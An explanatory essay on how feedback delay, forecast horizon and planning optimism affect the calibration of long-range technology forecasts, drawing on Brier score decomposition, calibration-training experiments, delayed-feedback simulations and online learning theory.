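# Feedback Delay and Calibration in Long-Range Technology Forecasts

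## What calibration, optimism, horizon and feedback delay are

A long-range technology forecast is a prediction, made years or decades ahead, of what a technology will do, what it will cost or when it will arrive. Governments and companies use such forecasts to set budgets and make investments, and many recent ones concern artificial intelligence. The outcome often comes so late that the forecaster has changed jobs or forgotten the forecast before anyone can check it. Psychologists, statisticians and researchers who study large projects have asked whether forecasts become less accurate or more optimistic as they look further ahead, and whether the long wait for results is part of the reason. Their answers depend on a few terms that are easy to confuse.

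### A ten-year forecast and what its authors could learn

In March 2015 the World Economic Forum surveyed executives and experts in information technology about 21 technological "tipping points". One was driverless cars making up 10% of all cars on US roads. The Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015), which drew on 816 responses, reports that 78.2% of respondents expected this by 2025. The average expected year was 2026, excluding respondents who answered "never".

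The forecast missed by a factor of several thousand. The FHWA, the US highway agency, counted about 259 million light-duty vehicles in 2023, so 10% would be about 26 million. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had 3,067 vehicles capable of driverless operation, according to a recall filing with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Other companies had driverless cars too, but far too few to close the gap. The average date of 2026 was also too early. Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). Even 20,000 would be less than a tenth of 1% of the cars on the road.

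The respondents could not know for certain that they were wrong until the end of 2025, but good evidence came much sooner. BNN Bloomberg (2020) reported that in October 2020 Waymo's customers in part of the Phoenix area could hail a driverless minivan from a fleet of more than 300. US dealers sold 16.2 million new light vehicles in 2025, according to Manzi (2025) in *Market Beat*. At that rate, driverless cars would have had to make up nearly a third of all sales from late 2020 to reach 26 million by the end of 2025. Anyone who revisited the forecast in late 2020 could have cut its probability to almost nothing, five years before it came due. By April 2025 the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) stated that "large-scale rollout will be slower than once anticipated".

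It is harder to say how much a respondent should learn from this one miss. The 78.2% is a share of people, and nobody had to state a probability. A respondent who ticked "10 years" may have been nearly certain or barely leaning that way. Even a forecaster who had given a 78% probability could miss once and still be well calibrated, since events with a 78% chance fail to happen about one time in five. Judging a forecaster requires many probabilistic forecasts and a way to score them.

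### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination, which some papers call resolution, is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. The Brier score reflects both. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues give the example of a 90% forecast, which scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

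The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and states q. The expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the second term depends on the stated forecast, and it is zero when q equals p. Scoring by the gap without squaring it would not be proper, because a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a gap of 0.42 from stating 70% and only 0.30 from stating 100%.

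The table below scores ten invented forecasts, each that some technology will reach a stated milestone by a stated date.

| Forecast | Stated probability | Milestone reached? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| 4 | 90% | no | 0.81 |
| 5 | 90% | no | 0.81 |
| 6 | 30% | yes | 0.49 |
| 7 | 30% | no | 0.09 |
| 8 | 30% | no | 0.09 |
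| 9 | 30% | no | 0.09 |
| 10 | 30% | no | 0.09 |

The gaps sum to 2.50, so the Brier score is 0.25, no better than saying 50% every time. Yet the forecaster plainly knew something, because three of the five milestones marked 90% came about and only one of the five marked 30%. A split that Allan Murphy published in 1973 brings this out. In the wording of Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, it runs:

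Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, which is the share of all the events that happened. Here the base rate is 40%, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Miscalibration is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the frequencies in their groups. The forecaster said 90% where 60% happened and 30% where 20% happened, so miscalibration is the average of 0.3² and 0.1², or 0.05. Discrimination is the average squared difference between the group frequencies and the base rate. Both 60% and 20% are 0.2 away from 40%, so discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04. Adding the first two terms and subtracting the third gives 0.24 + 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.25.

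*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the parts are also differences between Brier scores. If the forecaster had said 60% and 20% instead of 90% and 30%, the score would have been 0.20 instead of 0.25, and this difference of 0.05 is the miscalibration.

A second forecaster might give all ten milestones a 40% chance. Exactly 40% of them happen, so calibration is perfect. Discrimination is zero, because the forecasts don't separate likely milestones from unlikely ones. The Brier score is 0.24, which is better than the first forecaster's, but the forecasts wouldn't help a planner choose which of the ten technologies to prepare for. This forecaster has a slight unfair advantage in the comparison, because nobody knows the exact base rate in advance. Even so, good calibration alone is easy to achieve. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy notes in its review of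 the record of long-range forecasting that anyone can look well calibrated by giving 50% to heads on a fair coin toss.

Ten forecasts are far too few to judge a forecaster's calibration. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives five events a 90% chance would still see three or fewer of them happen about 8% of the time. Collecting a larger sample of ten-year forecasts can take most of a career.

### Optimism and overconfidence

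Optimism here means signed error toward earlier dates, lower costs, larger benefits or faster progress. If a ministry expected a project to open in 2030 and it opened in 2034, the forecast was four years too optimistic. If the project cost 150 million against an estimate of 100 million, the cost was 50% above the estimate, so the estimate was optimistic. If it drew 60,000 passengers a day against a forecast of 80,000, the benefits forecast was optimistic too. For AI, optimism means expecting capabilities sooner than they come, whether or not the forecaster expects their consequences to be good. A researcher who fears that dangerous AI will arrive by 2030 has made an optimistic forecast if it arrives in 2040.

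When forecasters estimate the probability that milestones will be reached by given dates, optimism makes their average probability higher than the share of milestones reached. The forecaster in the table gave an average probability of 60%, but only 40% of the milestones were reached. If the questions had asked whether each technology would *fail* to arrive, the same optimism would have made the probabilities too low.

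Overconfidence is a different fault. An overconfident forecaster gives probabilities that are too extreme or ranges that are too narrow, in whichever direction the error lies. A forecaster can have either fault without the other, as other imaginary forecasters of the same ten milestones illustrate.

| Forecaster | Says for milestones 1–5 (60% reached) | Says for milestones 6–10 (20% reached) | Average stated | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
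|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 90% | 30% | 60% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Base rate only | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Overconfident, not optimistic | 80% | 0% | 40% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Optimistic, not overconfident | 60% | 50% | 55% | 0.045 | 0.04 | 0.245 |
| Recalibrated | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The forecaster who says 80% and 0% is overconfident about both groups, and the two errors cancel in the average. The one who says 60% and 50% leans toward progress but is, if anything, underconfident about the second group. Four of the five forecasters have identical discrimination. Readers of a study that reports only Brier scores would find it hard to distinguish these forecasters and could not tell whether any of them was optimistic.

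### Horizon and feedback delay

Horizon is the time from making a forecast to the date it is about. Feedback delay is the time from making a forecast to receiving usable information about its error. The two can differ, though people tend to treat them as one thing because they are equal when somebody checks a forecast only once, on its due date. A ten-year forecast that a team reviews every year against sales, prices or test results has a long horizon but a short feedback delay, while a one-month forecast that nobody checks has an unlimited delay.

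The second situation is also common among long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy found no sign that the people who ran or funded even the best-known long-range forecasting studies had ever checked the results. Vague wording has the same effect. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether it came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of users or millions, so people learned little when its due date passed.

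Revising a forecast differs from getting feedback on it. Merkle and Hartman describe a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, in which competitors updated their probabilities daily on questions that stayed open for anything from under a week to several months. Each update was a new forecast with a shorter horizon, and it could not be scored until the question closed. However, the news that moved a competitor from 70% to 20% provided some information about how good the earlier forecast was. This is intermediate feedback, meaning information about a forecast's quality that arrives before the target date.

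Intermediate feedback can mislead. Waymo's fleet grew slowly at first, from more than 300 vehicles in late 2020 to the 444 listed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). A reviewer who extended a straight line through those two numbers would have correctly concluded that the 10% forecast would fail, but would have greatly underestimated the next 22 months, when the fleet grew almost sevenfold.

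### Three claims to test

The common suspicion about long-range forecasts combines three claims: error grows with horizon, optimism grows with horizon, and feedback delay itself causes part of the growth. Any one of these could be true even if the others are false, and each requires different evidence.

To show that error grows with horizon, researchers need similar questions at several horizons, comparable forecasters, and a baseline for each horizon. Tetlock and colleagues did this with experts' forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years. The baseline matters because long-range questions can be harder to score well on for reasons unrelated to skill. If an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who states the base rate can expect a Brier score of about 0.02 over one year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one occurrence is 18%, and the same forecaster can expect a score of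 about 0.15. The expected error is about seven times larger, even though the forecaster is perfectly calibrated at both horizons. A real loss of skill would appear as a smaller lead over the base rate, and decomposing the Brier score would then show whether calibration or discrimination had worsened.

Testing whether optimism grows with horizon requires signed errors, but averaging them can be misleading. Suppose a milestone has the same chance of arriving each month until it does, and a forecaster correctly puts the median wait at ten years. The milestone can come at most ten years early but may come decades late, so the average wait is about 14.4 years and the forecaster looks more than four years too optimistic. With a median of twenty years, the gap is nearly nine years, so optimism seems to grow with horizon even though the forecaster is unbiased. A fairer test counts how often events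 arrive after the median date, which should be half the time at every horizon. Researchers also have to include technologies that have not yet arrived, because dropping them removes the most optimistic forecasts from the sample. They must also say whether they measure errors in years or as a proportion of the horizon, because three months late on a one-year forecast and thirty months late on a ten-year forecast are both errors of 25%.

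The claim about delay is the hardest to test, because in most records horizon and delay rise together. Distant questions are also harder, and the people who answer them may be promoting a project. Forecasters may also commit the planning fallacy, underestimating the time or cost of their own task despite knowing that similar tasks overran, which can happen even with prompt feedback. A clean test would hold the horizon fixed and vary only the wait for results, for instance by giving randomly chosen forecasters their results at once and the others theirs much later, then comparing both groups on new questions. For ten-year forecasts, this would take more than ten years. Comparing organisations that review their forecasts every year with those that do not is quicker but gives weaker evidence, since those that review may simply care more about accuracy. Delay could harm forecasts both by keeping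 forecasters from seeing and correcting their errors and by giving them less reason to take care if they expect no check. An experiment could separate these effects by promising everyone a score and withholding it from half.

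## How forecasters learn from outcomes and what delay takes away

To learn from a forecast, a forecaster has to make it, record it, observe the outcome, compare the two and correct later forecasts. A long delay can disrupt each step, though some of these problems are easier to prevent than others. Psychologists have shown that prompt feedback can improve calibration, at least in the laboratory, but hardly anyone has studied feedback that takes years to arrive.

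### What goes wrong at each step

Suppose that in January 2015 an analyst at an energy agency gives an 80% chance that a new type of battery will sell below a certain price by the end of 2024. The analyst has to define the price exactly. If the analyst forgot to specify whether it includes the casing and electronics, colleagues can settle this a month later by asking. After ten years, the product may have changed so much that neither definition fits.

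The agency also has to keep a record of the probability, which may be lost if it reorganises its files or publishes only the conclusion. If only memory is left, the analyst is likely to show hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how strongly they expected it. Fischhoff and Beyth (1975), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. Students who believed an event had happened tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. However long the delay, a written probability prevents an analyst from misremembering 80% as 60% after a miss and underestimating their error.

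The analyst may have left the agency by the time the outcome is known. If 15% of the agency's analysts leave each year, 85% of those who make a one-year forecast will still be there for the result, but only about 20% of those who make a ten-year forecast will. Someone else can compare the forecast with the outcome, but may not know why the analyst expected the price to fall. Over ten years, other events, such as new subsidies or a jump in metal prices, will also have affected the price, making it hard to tell bad judgement from bad luck.

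Finally, the lesson may be out of date. If the agency replaced its cost model in 2020, a forecast from the old model that proves wrong in 2024 is little evidence about the agency's 2025 forecasts. Correcting for the old model's errors could even make the new forecasts worse. If events that the old model gave an 80% chance happened only 65% of the time, but the new model is well calibrated, subtracting 15 points from the new model's probabilities would make them too low.

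Good records and a stable subject would remove most of these problems, but delay would still slow learning. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes a forecaster who predicts a series of similar events, all with the same unknown chance of happening. The forecaster starts with no idea of that chance. After seeing n outcomes, of which r were "yes", the forecaster gives the next event a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2), so the first forecast is 50%. Suppose the true chance is 20% and the forecaster makes one forecast a year. If results take a year and two of the first ten are "yes", the forecast in year 11 will be 3/12, or 25%. If results take ten years, equally good reasoning will still give a forecast of 50% in year 10, and the forecaster will not have ten results until the end of year 19.

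### Training people with prompt feedback

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) describes the best-known attempt to teach calibration. In each of the first experiment's 11 sessions, participants assessed 200 probabilities and then received detailed feedback. They improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

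Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, report retesting some of the same people between three months and a year later. The test had 500 questions with two possible answers each, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people. Participants chose an answer and gave a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right. The test compared 15 trained people with 12 untrained people and eight experts, who were psychologists and research assistants familiar with the research on overconfidence.

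| Group | Average stated probability minus share correct | Miscalibration | Share of answers given 100% | Share of those that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | +5.7 points | 0.0118 | 22.4% | 85% |
| Trained | −2.9 points | 0.0055 | 9.6% | 96% |
| Experts | −6.8 points | 0.0100 | 7.7% | 97% |

The trained group had about half the miscalibration of the untrained group. During training, they had learned how their stated probabilities compared with their success rates but not which answers were correct, so they could not have done better by remembering answers. All eight experts were underconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest that the experts knew about the usual overconfidence and overcorrected for it. The researchers find this moderately encouraging because it implies that people can learn from other people's errors. An agency with high staff turnover depends on this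 kind of learning.

The trained group may also have been lucky that the test was about as hard as its training. All three groups were more overconfident, or at least less underconfident, on hard questions than on easy ones, and training did not make people noticeably better at adjusting to difficulty. When the share of correct answers fell by 20 points between the easy and hard questions, the trained group's average confidence fell by only about 6 points. The experts' fell by 12, which was still too little. If distant questions are harder and forecasters lower their confidence too little, overconfidence will grow with horizon even if feedback delay has no effect.

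Later experiments suggest that the kind of feedback matters. Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Some participants learned only the outcomes before later sessions, while others received one of three kinds of performance summary. Calibration summaries made participants better calibrated and less prone to give probabilities that were too high.

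Calibration feedback does not always reduce overconfidence, though. Sieck and Arkes (2005) asked participants to judge whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult a statistical equation that classified 77% of the jurors correctly, but they seldom did. They did worse than the equation and were highly overconfident. In two experiments, neither outcome feedback nor calibration feedback reduced their overconfidence. In a third, an enhanced form of calibration feedback reduced it and led participants to rely more on the equation.

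Most of this research used questions whose answers the experimenters already had. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) studied real forecasts in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*. In their study, which they call exploratory, 153 business students each made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores. This suggests that practice on general questions can help with forecasts on another subject, which would be useful to people whose own results take years. But football results come within days, and whether the benefit would extend to ten-year forecasts about batteries is uncertain.

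### Weather forecasters and the conditions for expertise

Weather forecasters are the standard example of a profession with good calibration. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed operational and experimental programmes in the United States and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures. A forecaster who predicts the next day's weather every day gets 365 results a year. Dawid points out that weather forecasters do not make a whole year's forecasts in advance, so they can use earlier results when making later forecasts. Someone who contributes to a study of technology in 2035 and then takes another job may never make another such forecast after learning the results.

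The comparison does not prove that quick feedback explains the difference, because weather forecasters also have good instruments and a subject that obeys known physical laws. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) treats regularity and feedback as separate requirements. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied professionals with impressive intuitions, such as fire commanders. They agreed that intuitive skill requires an environment regular enough to provide valid cues, and enough practice and rapid, clear feedback to learn them. A nurse can learn to recognise an infection in a newborn before the blood test comes back because the early signs exist and the nurse sees many sick infants.

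Kahneman and Klein also describe how delay might produce overconfidence. Finance professionals and intelligence analysts may receive plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, some of which supports their confidence, but the feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". They may therefore carry confidence from tasks they do well into tasks they do badly. This could plausibly explain why an engineer who predicts next year's model well is too sure about the next decade. However, Kahneman and Klein base this account on their reading of research about professionals and did not test it with an experiment on delay.

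They also object to blaming delay, arguing in the same article that experts fail at long-term political forecasts because large historical developments are too complex to predict. If so, the experts would do no better with instant results, because there would be no cues to learn. Technology may be more regular than politics, especially where costs have followed a steady trend, but parts of it may be just as unpredictable. Even then, feedback could teach forecasters the base rate, and stating it every time would remove their overconfidence without adding any discrimination.

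Fast feedback does not guarantee that forecasters learn. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt just as sure about each new candidate. Kahneman and Klein also describe an early twentieth-century physician who predicted which patients would develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he infected the patients by examining their tongues without washing his hands in between. A technology forecast can also affect its own result, for example by attracting investment, and the forecaster may then learn the wrong lesson from a success.

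### Experiments that vary the delay

None of the evidence so far compares short delays with long ones. The closest research concerns managers choosing between actions that take effect at different speeds. In *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman give the example of a plant manager who divides workers' time between production, maintenance and process improvement. More time on production raises output almost at once. Maintenance takes longer to have an effect, and process improvement longer still. A manager who cuts maintenance sees output rise, concludes that the decision was right, and may not connect it with the breakdowns that follow.

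Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009), in *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, used a computer model to test four rules by which a simulated manager could learn to allocate effort among activities. The simplest rule favours whatever has coincided with good results, while the most sophisticated knows the correct form of the relationship between effort and output and estimates its parameters by regression. Each rule links current output to past decisions by assuming how long each activity takes to work. All four rules reliably reached the best allocation when there was no delay or when the manager knew its length. When the manager misjudged the delay, learning slowed considerably, even with the more sophisticated rules, and in many cases the manager wandered between allocations or settled on a poor one.

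These are simulations, so they show how delay could affect people who learn in one of these ways. They also suggest that much of the trouble comes from linking results to the wrong causes. Dated forecasts help here. If the agency wrote down in 2015 what it expected by the end of 2024, it knows which forecast to compare with the 2024 price. It may still misjudge why the forecast failed, but it will know how large the error was.

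Delay also makes a manager's task more complex. Rahmandad (2008), in *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*, found in simulations that the number of situations a learner must distinguish grows exponentially with the length of the delay. A manager who chooses among three actions each quarter has three cases to compare if results depend only on the latest choice, but 3⁵, or 243, if they depend on the last five. This problem is less severe for forecasters whose predictions have little influence on events, since they don't have to separate the effects of their own past decisions.

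*Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* describes an experiment in which 249 people recruited online ran a simulated service company. In each of four practice rounds, they set pay and the organisation of work for 24 simulated quarters. They could make a moderate profit by keeping labour costs low, or 50% more by investing in skilled employees, a strategy that cost money at first and paid off later. The experimenters randomly assigned participants to short or long delays, and to results with or without random noise. Participants with long delays ended up further from the more profitable strategy and earned less. The effect was statistically clear, but delay, noise and the participants' backgrounds together explained no more than 7% of the differences between participants.

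Rahmandad and Gary (2020), in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, report two experiments with the same kind of simulation, with experienced managers among the participants. Longer delays again drew both managers and other participants towards strategies with quick returns. Delay and uncertainty could also lead people to stick with the strategy they had favoured from the start. Managers were more confident in their initial ideas, so they did worse than the others when those ideas did not fit the task. This persistence seems more relevant to long-range forecasting than the preference for quick returns, because a forecaster who gets no clear results has little reason to abandon a first opinion, and experience may make that opinion firmer. The opinion need not be optimistic, since someone who starts out pessimistic could be just as slow to change.

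None of these experiments varied delay over years, and none measured the calibration of long-range forecasts. A simulated quarter passes as soon as a participant enters the next decision, so nobody has to remember a ten-year-old argument or take over a departed colleague's work. A short delay can even help some kinds of learning. In several experiments on studying, people remembered corrected answers better when the corrections were delayed than when they were immediate. No experiment seems to have randomly assigned forecasters to learn their results after one year or after ten, so the claim that years of delay worsen calibration remains an inference from much shorter studies.

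### How many results it takes to find an error

Part of the cost of delay is a matter of arithmetic and needs no experiment. Suppose a forecaster gives many events an 80% chance, but only 65% of such events happen. This is a serious error, yet it takes many forecasts to tell it from bad luck. With a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the error, the number of independent forecasts required is approximately

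n = [1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)]² / (0.80 − 0.65)²

The result is about 63 forecasts. The first square root reflects how much the success rate would vary if the forecaster were well calibrated, and the second reflects how much it varies at the true rate of 65%. Because the denominator is the square of the error, larger errors take far fewer forecasts to detect. If only half of the events happened, about 17 forecasts would be enough.

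Suppose the forecaster makes nine such forecasts at the start of each year, reaching 63 in year 7. The last of these comes due at the end of year 7 if they are one-year forecasts, but at the end of year 16 if they are ten-year forecasts. By the end of year 16, the forecaster will have made 144 ten-year forecasts, and 81 of them will still be unresolved. The forecaster would have to wait until the end of year 32 to collect 200 results, the number that participants in the calibration training got from a single session.

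This calculation assumes that the forecasts are independent. Technology forecasts often are not. The price of batteries, the sales of electric cars and the use of batteries on the power grid may all depend on the price of lithium. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of r, the variance of the success rate is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be for independent outcomes. The n forecasts therefore carry as much information as

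n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 63 forecasts are worth 63/7.2, or about 9. The chance of detecting the error falls from 80% to roughly one in four. Making more forecasts of the same kind hardly helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/r, which here is 10. Even a thousand forecasts would be worth fewer than ten independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, the forecaster could reach the equivalent of 63, but it would take 169 forecasts.

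Long horizons probably make this worse. The one-year forecasts cover seven separate years. If outcomes within each year have a correlation of 0.1 but different years are independent, each group of nine forecasts carries as much information as five independent ones, and the whole set as much as 35. The ten-year forecasts all cover years 7 to 10, so a recession or a breakthrough in those years could affect all 63. If this gives every pair a correlation of 0.1, the set carries only as much information as about nine independent forecasts. The forecaster with the longer horizon waits nine more years and then learns about a quarter as much. These numbers depend on the assumed correlations, which are hard to estimate from a short record. Forecasting unrelated subjects would reduce the problem, but few experts know several well.

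Correlation also affects how well calibrated a careful forecaster should expect to be. Suppose a breakthrough has a 50% chance of happening, and ten milestones will all happen if it does and none will if it doesn't. The right probability for each milestone is 50%, but the forecaster will look badly calibrated on this set either way. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, reviewed the mathematics for forecasters whose probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. If such forecasters know all the earlier outcomes each time they make a forecast, they should always expect to be well calibrated in the long run. If they don't know those outcomes and consider the events interchangeable, they should expect this only if they also consider the events independent.

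If the ten milestones come due one at a time, the forecaster learns from the first success that the breakthrough has happened and can then give the other nine a probability of 100%. Someone who had to make all ten forecasts in advance could not update them this way, so a poor result on a single set of long-range forecasts can reflect one shared surprise instead of bad judgement. Forecasters can also expect to be calibrated when they are not. Dawid proved that coherent forecasters who see each result before making the next forecast must be certain of their own long-run calibration, however bad their record looks. He regarded this as a problem for the theory because real forecasters are seldom well calibrated, and sensible forecasters know this about themselves.

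### The cost of delay in online learning theory

Online learning theory, a branch of computer science, gives a more general estimate of how much delay can worsen forecasts. It covers forecasters who make a long series of predictions and adjust them as results come in. Its usual measure is regret, which is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of the fixed strategy in a given set that was best in hindsight. The set might contain five forecasting models, which the forecaster can combine in different proportions each round. The theory bounds regret in the worst case, without assuming anything about what produces the outcomes. If each result arrives before the next forecast, good methods keep regret over T rounds to the order of √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

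Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), in *On Delayed Prediction of Individual Sequences*, analyzed prediction when every result arrives D rounds late. One solution is to have D + 1 forecasters take turns. With annual forecasts and a ten-year horizon, D is 9, so ten forecasters each make a forecast every tenth year. Each forecaster's previous result arrives before their next turn, so each works as if there were no delay. But each makes only T/(D + 1) of the T forecasts and learns only from those. Their individual regret is of the order of √(T/(D + 1)), so their total regret is of the order of √((D + 1)T).

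In the worst case, no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. If outcomes came in runs of D + 1 identical results, the forecaster would learn nothing about a run until it was over, so there would be fewer chances to learn and each mistake would count D + 1 times. For ten-year forecasts made annually, the bound is √10, or about 3.2, times as high as for one-year forecasts. Reaching the same average regret takes ten times as many rounds.

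The result assumes that the loss on each forecast has an upper limit and that a mixture of strategies does no worse than the average of its parts, as is true of the Brier score. It also assumes that the delay is fixed and known, and that every outcome eventually arrives and is matched to the right forecast. An agency that loses its records does not meet these conditions and could do worse. Low regret also doesn't guarantee good calibration, because the best strategy in the set may be badly calibrated.

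Delay may do less harm than the worst case suggests. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that delay multiplies regret when outcomes can follow any pattern, but only adds to it when they are random draws from a process that stays the same. If the process is stable, the forecaster makes uninformed forecasts until the first results arrive and then catches up, as in Dawid's example of events with a constant chance. Results from 2015 can still correct the energy agency's forecasts in 2025 if the agency has always been too optimistic by about the same amount, but they will be much less useful if its errors change direction as new battery types and policies appear.

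## Planning optimism and distance in time

Past results improve later forecasts only if people apply them. People predicting how long their own work will take often know that their earlier predictions were too optimistic, yet make the same mistake again. Psychologists have documented this mostly with tasks that take days or weeks. They have also tested whether people expect better results when an event, or news of its outcome, is further off. Distance in time can make people more hopeful about how well they will perform, but it can also make them expect a job to take longer.

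### Plans and past experience

In 1979, Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own tasks will take despite past overruns. As Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) explain in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Kahneman and Tversky distinguished two ways of making a prediction. People who take the inside view work from the details of the task, while people who take the outside view start from the results of similar tasks. A student who expects to finish a thesis in five weeks by writing two chapters a week is taking the inside view. To take the outside view, the student would ask how late earlier assignments were or how long other students took.

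Buehler and colleagues asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses when they would submit them. The 33 who had finished when the researchers stopped checking, two semesters later, had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took 55.5. Of the 37 students, 11 (about 30%) finished by the date they had predicted. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half had finished by that date. Their predictions were still informative, since those who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

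The same researchers found optimism in several shorter tasks.

| Task | Average predicted time | Average actual time | Overrun | Finished by predicted time | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 64% | 30% | – |
| Coursework planned for the next week | 5.8 days | 10.7 days | 84% | 37% | 74% |
| Personal tasks planned for the next week | 5.0 days | 9.2 days | 84% | 43% | 70% |
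| Coursework planned for the next two weeks | 6.0 days | 7.1 days | 18% | 44% | 84% |
| One-hour computer tutorial | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 24% | 29% | – |

The average times leave out tasks that people never finished, so the true overruns were larger. The students were overconfident as well as optimistic. In the two-week study, they gave themselves an 84% chance of finishing on time, but only 44% did. The thesis had the longest horizon but not the largest proportional overrun, although the tasks are too different for this comparison to be strong evidence.

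In the study of tasks for the next week, students who were told that the researchers would compare their predictions with the results were just as optimistic as the others. This counts against the idea that people are optimistic only because they expect nobody to check, though the students had little to lose by being wrong.

To find out why experience had so little influence, Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while making a prediction. About 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the task, 7% were about past experience, and 3% were about problems that might arise. Students also tended to blame their past delays on temporary and unusual causes. An academic who blames an unproductive weekend on visiting in-laws can still expect to get everything done on a weekend without them.

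In another experiment, 123 students predicted when they would complete a computer tutorial. One group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. A second group also described a plausible way in which they would finish this assignment at their usual time. Recall alone made little difference, as those students underestimated their completion time by 1.0 days, compared with 1.3 days in a control group. The second group underestimated it by only 0.1 days, and 60% of them finished by the time they had predicted. However, the average size of the error, ignoring its direction, was about two days in every group. The exercise made some students too pessimistic, which offset the optimism of others without making individual predictions more accurate. Reference class forecasting applies the same idea to large projects by correcting an estimate with the record of comparable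 projects.

People are less optimistic about other people's work. Buehler and colleagues had 123 other students each predict when someone in the control group would finish. These observers knew the student's own prediction, and most also saw how close to deadlines the student usually finished. They predicted 8.5 days on average, while the students had predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's past, which only one of the 41 students had done. But the observers overestimated by 1.7 days on average, and their errors were no smaller than the students' own. In the four experiments of *Perspectives on prediction*, people who pictured their own task from an onlooker's viewpoint predicted longer completion times and were less biased.

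### Distance from the task

Several researchers, including Gilovich, Kerr and Medvec (1993, cited in Kanten's *Looking at the World from a Distance*), have found that people expect to do better at tasks that are further in the future. In *The role of temporal distance on forecasting the difficulty of goal pursuits*, people rated goal-related tasks as easier at every future date than they would be now. But forecasts made two days ahead were generally accurate when the researchers followed them up, so people are not always wrong to expect a task to be easier later.

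*Predicting the Near and Distant Future* (Nussbaum, Liberman and Trope, 2006) tested when distance in time raises confidence. According to Kanten, participants in one experiment predicted how well they would do on a quiz to be taken either in the same session or a month later. Some expected multiple-choice questions and others expected harder, open-ended ones. Those expecting multiple-choice questions were more confident about the immediate quiz, but the format made no difference to confidence about the later one. Distance raised confidence in the open-ended quiz and left confidence in the multiple-choice quiz unchanged.

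Nussbaum and colleagues explain this with construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events in more general terms and pay less attention to details. Someone planning a conference may think about its purpose when it is a year away and about the seating when it is a day away. Ignoring details makes people more optimistic when the details are discouraging, but it should not have this effect when they are encouraging. The theory therefore does not predict that optimism always increases with distance in time.

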